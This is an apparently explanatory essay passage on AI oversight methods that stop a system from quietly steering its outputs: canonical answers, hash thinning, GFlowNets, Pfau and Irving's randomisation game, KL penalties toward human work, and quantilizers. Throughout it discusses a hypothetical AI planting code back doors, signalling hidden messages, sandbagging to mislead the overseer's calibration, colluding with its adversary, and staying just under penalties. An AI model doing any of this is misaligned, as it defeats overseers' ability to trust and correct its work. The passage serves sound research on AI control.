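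A canonical answer can also reveal information about the input. In the earlier array of 1,000 entries, the left half contains 30 marked entries if a hidden bit Q is 0 and 10 if it is 1, so the first marked entry tends to come sooner if Q is 0. If the marks are scattered at random within each half, an observer can guess Q correctly about 70% of the time by checking whether the first marked entry is among the first 27 entries. With a randomly chosen marked entry, the observer can guess correctly 75% of the time, so the canonical rule removes little of this leak. But it stops Alice from raising the observer's accuracy to 100% by choosing which half to search, and from using the answer to send an unrelated message.

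Mistakes by the judge are a more serious problem. Suppose 10,000 invalid programs come before the first valid one in alphabetical order, and the judge would mistakenly accept each with probability 1 in 1,000. About ten invalid programs would then pass, and the chance that none does is less than 1 in 20,000. The first program the judge accepts is therefore almost certain to be invalid. A system that submits an ordinary good program avoids this risk because it doesn't search through thousands of bad candidates for one the judge wrongly accepts. On tasks such as research advice, where even careful judges disagree about what counts as valid, the alphabetically first acceptable answer is likely to be poor.

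### Thinning the valid set with a hash

Hashing connects the two approaches by narrowing V(x) towards a single random member. A hash function turns any text into a short string of bits. The overseer picks a hash function at random and also requires the output's hash to be k zeros. Each valid output meets this requirement with probability 1 in 2^k. If there are 1,024 valid programs and k is 10, one program meets it on average. Exactly one does about 37% of the time, none does about 37% of the time, and two or more do about 26% of the time.

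Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani used random conditions of this kind to study formulas with at most one solution. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that the two wanted to know whether NP-complete problems are hard only because they have many solutions. They found that satisfying a formula with a unique solution is still NP-hard if the reduction between problems may use random numbers.

Once the overseer has chosen the hash function, there may be only one acceptable output, as with a canonical answer. But a different function would usually select a different output, and each valid output is equally likely to be selected. Some functions leave no acceptable output, which the overseer could avoid by asking for the valid output with the lowest hash value. A debate could in principle check that Alice's output has the lowest value, since Bob could refute her by presenting a valid output with a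 lower one.

The overseer does not know how many valid outputs there are, so k has to be found by experiment. Pfau and Irving describe the usual procedure of raising k until the expected reward drops. The value of k at which the reward drops measures how many ways there are to earn it, and this value differs from input to input.

They reject hashing because no efficient algorithm can meet the requirement when k is large. An honest system would have to generate valid outputs until one had the right hash, which takes about a thousand attempts for k = 10 and about a trillion for k = 40. Practical tasks may leave thousands of free bits, so k would have to be in the thousands, and no computer could make the roughly 2^k attempts needed.

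A smaller k is feasible but barely restricts Alice. AISI points out that if the hash covers the text of a solution, a system can keep rewording the text until the hash meets the requirement. Suppose a program leaves 1,000 free bits in its variable names and k is 20. Alice can include her security flaw first, then try about a million combinations of names. An honest system needs the same number of attempts. The requirement reduces the free bits from 1,000 to 980 without making flawed programs any rarer.

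For this reason AISI wants to identify the important parts of a solution and restrict those. For instance, if a research group has already named 16 equally promising experiments, the overseer can hash only the names and require the system to recommend the experiment whose name has the lowest hash. Rewording the advice would not change which experiment that is. But somebody still has to decide which 16 experiments qualify, and if Alice writes the list, she can leave one out.

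AISI also asks how to set the restriction when a system may deliberately underperform. Suppose a task leaves 20 free bits, but Alice starts giving poor answers once k exceeds 12. An overseer who stops raising k at that point would conclude that the task leaves only 12 free bits, and Alice would keep control of the other 8.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

Training can also aim to make the system itself choose at random, instead of filtering its outputs. A GFlowNet is a model trained to produce each output with probability proportional to its reward. If every valid output earns 1 and every invalid one earns 0, a perfectly trained GFlowNet is equally likely to produce any member of V(x), so its choice carries no hidden message and serves no hidden objective. Such a model is the policy U, the standard used earlier for an unbiased choice.

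With graded rewards, the reward has to separate good outputs sharply from poor ones. Suppose 100 good outputs earn 1 each and a million poor ones earn 0.01 each. The poor outputs have a total weight of 10,000 and the good ones 100, so about 99% of draws are poor. Cubing the rewards first would reduce this to about 1%.

Pfau and Irving see two practical obstacles. First, they expect that in most cases nobody can compute the policy with the most randomness, or entropy, among those that earn a high reward. A safety argument about the policy that training produces therefore cannot rely on the good properties of that ideal policy. Second, training can increase a policy's entropy without making it safer. Suppose a program has 1,000 free bits in its variable names and one more bit that determines whether it is secure. A system that picks names at random but always writes the insecure version has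 1,000 of the 1,001 possible bits of entropy, or 99.9%.

Even the ideal policy would reproduce the common flaws in V(x). If 30% of valid programs have a security hole, a random draw has a 30% chance of having one. Random choice prevents a system from making the flaw more common or saving it for important targets, but an overseer who wants fewer flaws has to add security to the reward.

### The randomisation game

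Pfau and Irving propose to make a system randomise by having an opponent exploit any predictable preference. Each round of their game goes as follows:

1. Bob sees the input and secretly chooses a test that labels some outputs "evil".
2. Alice chooses an output without knowing the test.
3. If the test does not label her output evil, she wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce an output with a similar score that the test does not label evil. Otherwise Alice wins.

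The label "evil" is arbitrary, since Bob can choose any test, even one unrelated to harm. Because Alice doesn't know which test he has chosen, she has to spread her choices over many kinds of output. The overseer also has to keep giving Alice her ordinary reward, since otherwise she might escape by submitting an output so bad that Bob's good alternative doesn't score similarly.

Suppose there are four valid programs. Bob does best with a test that accepts one valid program and labels everything else evil. Alice then wins only if she submits the accepted program, because otherwise Bob can produce that program himself. The table gives Bob's best result against several of Alice's strategies.

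| How Alice chooses | Bob's best test accepts only | Bob wins |
|---|---|---:|
| Always program 1 | Program 2, 3 or 4 | 100% |
| Programs 1 and 2, half the time each | Program 3 or 4 | 100% |
| Program 1 40% of the time, the others 20% each | Program 2, 3 or 4 | 80% |
| Each program 25% of the time | Any one of the four | 75% |

Alice does best by choosing all four programs equally often. Bob must also be unpredictable, because if his tests accepted program 1 more often than the others, Alice would always submit it. Pfau and Irving argue that this is the only equilibrium when both players have unlimited computing power and the reward is pass/fail, so under those conditions Alice draws uniformly from V(x).

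They aim only to make the probability of a bad output one half. They assume that every bad output has a good one near it with a similar visible reward. This would be true, for example, if removing one or more subtle flaws from any bad output would make it good without lowering the reward much. They conclude from this assumption and the uniform equilibrium that at least half of Alice's outputs are good.

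The conclusion needs the stronger assumption that different bad outputs have different good neighbours. Suppose a program can have either, both or neither of two independent flaws. Of its four valid versions, only the one with neither flaw is good. Removing the flaws from any bad version gives that good version, so every bad output has a good neighbour, but a uniform draw is good only 25% of the time. With ten independent flaws, it would be good about 0.1% of the time. Pfau and Irving acknowledge that a finer analysis would have to define "near" precisely. That definition would also have to prevent many bad outputs from sharing one good neighbour.

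### Tests written as short prompts

With unlimited computing power, the game leads to the same uniform policy as ideal entropy training. Pfau and Irving expect the game's advantage to come from limiting Bob to a small set of useful tests. One way to limit him is to let him choose only a short prompt for a base model, a language model trained only to continue text. The test labels an output evil if the prompt makes the base model less likely to write it.

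In the earlier study of insecure code, a common flaw was writing messages to a log without removing line breaks. Suppose Bob's prompt is "remove line breaks from log messages", which makes the base model more likely to write a program that removes them. If Alice always writes a program that leaves them in, Bob wins by producing one that removes them and passes the same functional tests.

Short prompts would leave out most of the irrelevant differences between solutions. For example, no short prompt can describe an arbitrary renaming of a program's variables, so Alice would gain nothing by randomising the names. A 1,000-bit solution has up to 2^1000 possible outputs, but there are only about a thousand 10-bit prompts. If prompts whose length grows logarithmically with the solution's length can describe every property that matters for safety, Pfau and Irving expect training to converge exponentially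 faster than with entropy measured over individual words.

Bob must still be able and willing to produce the alternative. An alternative may exist but be hard to find, as with the alphabetically first solution. A system that favours a harmful kind of output would then go unpunished. Pfau and Irving warn that Alice and Bob might also collude if they share misaligned goals. Bob would then avoid the prompts that expose those goals, which is a form of exploration hacking.

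### Whether the game rewards harmful outputs

A reader of *Unexploitable search* objected that any set of tests that can describe harmful outputs will also contain the opposite tests. For example, Bob could use the prompt "keep line breaks in log messages", which makes the safe program count as evil. If Bob had only this prompt and its opposite, he would choose each half the time, and Alice's best response would be to write the insecure program half the time, even if she had previously written only secure programs. The reader saw no way to change the game to make harmful outputs rare, and considered this problem fatal.

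The first reply was that the ideal policy, which samples in proportion to reward, would mostly produce good outputs. If 99 of 100 valid programs are harmless, the uniform equilibrium produces a harmful one only 1% of the time, so a system that is always harmless is close to that equilibrium. The reader answered that this argument relies on the full equilibrium over all outputs, which the restricted set of tests was meant to replace.

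A further reply was that Bob prefers narrow tests, because Alice is less likely to satisfy them. If he has ten prompts, each accepting a different kind of output, and only one kind is harmful, Alice produces harmful outputs 10% of the time instead of 50%. But by the same reasoning, if nine of the ten prompts described different back doors and one described all harmless programs, the game would push Alice towards back doors 90% of the time. Another part of the reply was that harmful features are hard to combine without visibly spoiling the output. This would stop Alice from satisfying many harmful prompts at once, but the game would still reward her for satisfying one.

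The defence then distinguished three goals. The easiest is to stop Alice from settling on a narrow range of answers, so that her advice covers almost every reasonable experiment. A harder goal is to stop her from serving the same side objective across many tasks, and the hardest is to make harmful outputs rare. According to the defence, the game can probably achieve the first two but probably not the third for back doors in code, which concedes much of the objection.

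How much this matters depends on the task. An adviser who mentions an overlooked problem in only 10% of consultations will mention it about 30 times in 300, and the research group needs to hear it only once. For this kind of advice, forcing the system to vary its answers may be enough. But in a program that guards passwords, one back door can be enough for an attacker, and a method that sometimes rewards back doors would make an otherwise safe system worse.

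### Staying close to human work

The reader who raised the objection preferred to push outputs directly towards a trusted example. A person would take over at any point in the system's work and continue it as effectively and safely as possible. The overseer would train a second model to imitate these continuations, then penalise the main system for departing from them. The departure is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely the system is than the imitating model to produce an output, averaged over the system's outputs.

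Suppose people would introduce a certain back door in 1 program out of 1,000. A system that always introduced it would receive a penalty of about 10 bits per program. If people made a particular security mistake 30% of the time, a system that always made it would receive a penalty of only 1.7 bits. The penalty therefore works best against behaviour that would be strange for a person and does little about flaws that people commonly introduce. A careful saboteur can also stay close to human habits. Raising the frequency of the back door from 0.1% to 1% adds only about 0.02 bits per program to the penalty, so a modest hidden benefit could outweigh it.

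Pfau and Irving's first objection to entropy does not apply here, because the overseer doesn't need to compute an ideal random policy. The second applies to some extent, because a system could reduce its total penalty by imitating human variable names while keeping its back door. But a rare back door adds 10 bits to the penalty, whereas always writing the insecure version in the earlier example reduced entropy by only one bit.

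One commenter in the discussion initially said that the proposal shared the problems of entropy measured over individual words, but withdrew this after looking at the method more closely. The commenter still worried that a system held close to human continuations may not advance far beyond human ability, and that the method needs capable people to supply new continuations throughout training. For AI systems that do research at or above human level, the commenter did not want to assume that such people would be available. The commenter also asked how long training would take to remove a bad habit that appears early, such as importing an insecure software package in the first few lines, since a person who takes over later may keep using that package.

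Using the base model as the example instead of people would reduce the human work needed. The reader was wary of this because a base model might be scheming, and one too weak to scheme might be much less capable than people. A defender of the game thought an experiment comparing it with the KL penalty would be valuable.

### Choosing at random from the best human outputs

In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed a related method called a quantilizer. It starts with a trusted base distribution, such as the outputs people would produce. It ranks these outputs by score, keeps the best fraction q, and draws one at random from that fraction, with the same relative probabilities as in the base distribution. This limits how much more likely each output can become than it was in the base distribution.

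Suppose the base distribution contains 10,000 equally likely outputs and q is 1%. The quantilizer draws from the best 100, so each of them has a probability of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. In general, no output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so the expected cost is at most 1/q times the expected cost under the base distribution. If human outputs cause an average of £0.10 of damage per task, the quantilizer causes an average of at most £10. This bound holds for any non-negative costs, so the overseer does not need to know which outputs do the damage.

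This bound is much stronger than a limit on KL divergence, which is only an average. A quantilizer with q = 1% has a KL divergence of about 6.6 bits from its base distribution. If people sabotage 1 output in 100,000, the quantilizer sabotages at most 1 in 1,000. A different policy with the same KL divergence could sabotage about 46% of its outputs, because it could diverge from human behavior only by sabotaging more often.

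The overseer can get the same bound by drawing 100 outputs from the base distribution and using the one with the highest score. An output can be chosen only if it appears among the 100, and the chance of that is at most 100 times its base probability. Arcadia Alignment used this selection procedure, but drew the outputs from a language model instead of a trusted human source.

The overseer must control both the source and the random draw. If Alice supplies the 100 outputs, all of them can contain her back door, and the bound does not cover what the judge then selects. An AI model that imitates people may also have learned habits the people did not have. If Alice supplies only the scores, the bound still holds, but she can reach its full factor of 100 by giving the highest scores to outputs that serve her hidden objective.

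The bound is most useful for rare harms. If 30% of human programs have a security hole, multiplying by 100 gives no limit, although a score that rewards security could still lower the rate. For tasks beyond ordinary human ability, the overseer must also accept a weaker guarantee. If people would come up with a particular experimental design once in a million attempts, a quantilizer needs q to be about one in a million to produce it regularly. It may then produce harmful outputs up to a million times as often as people do.
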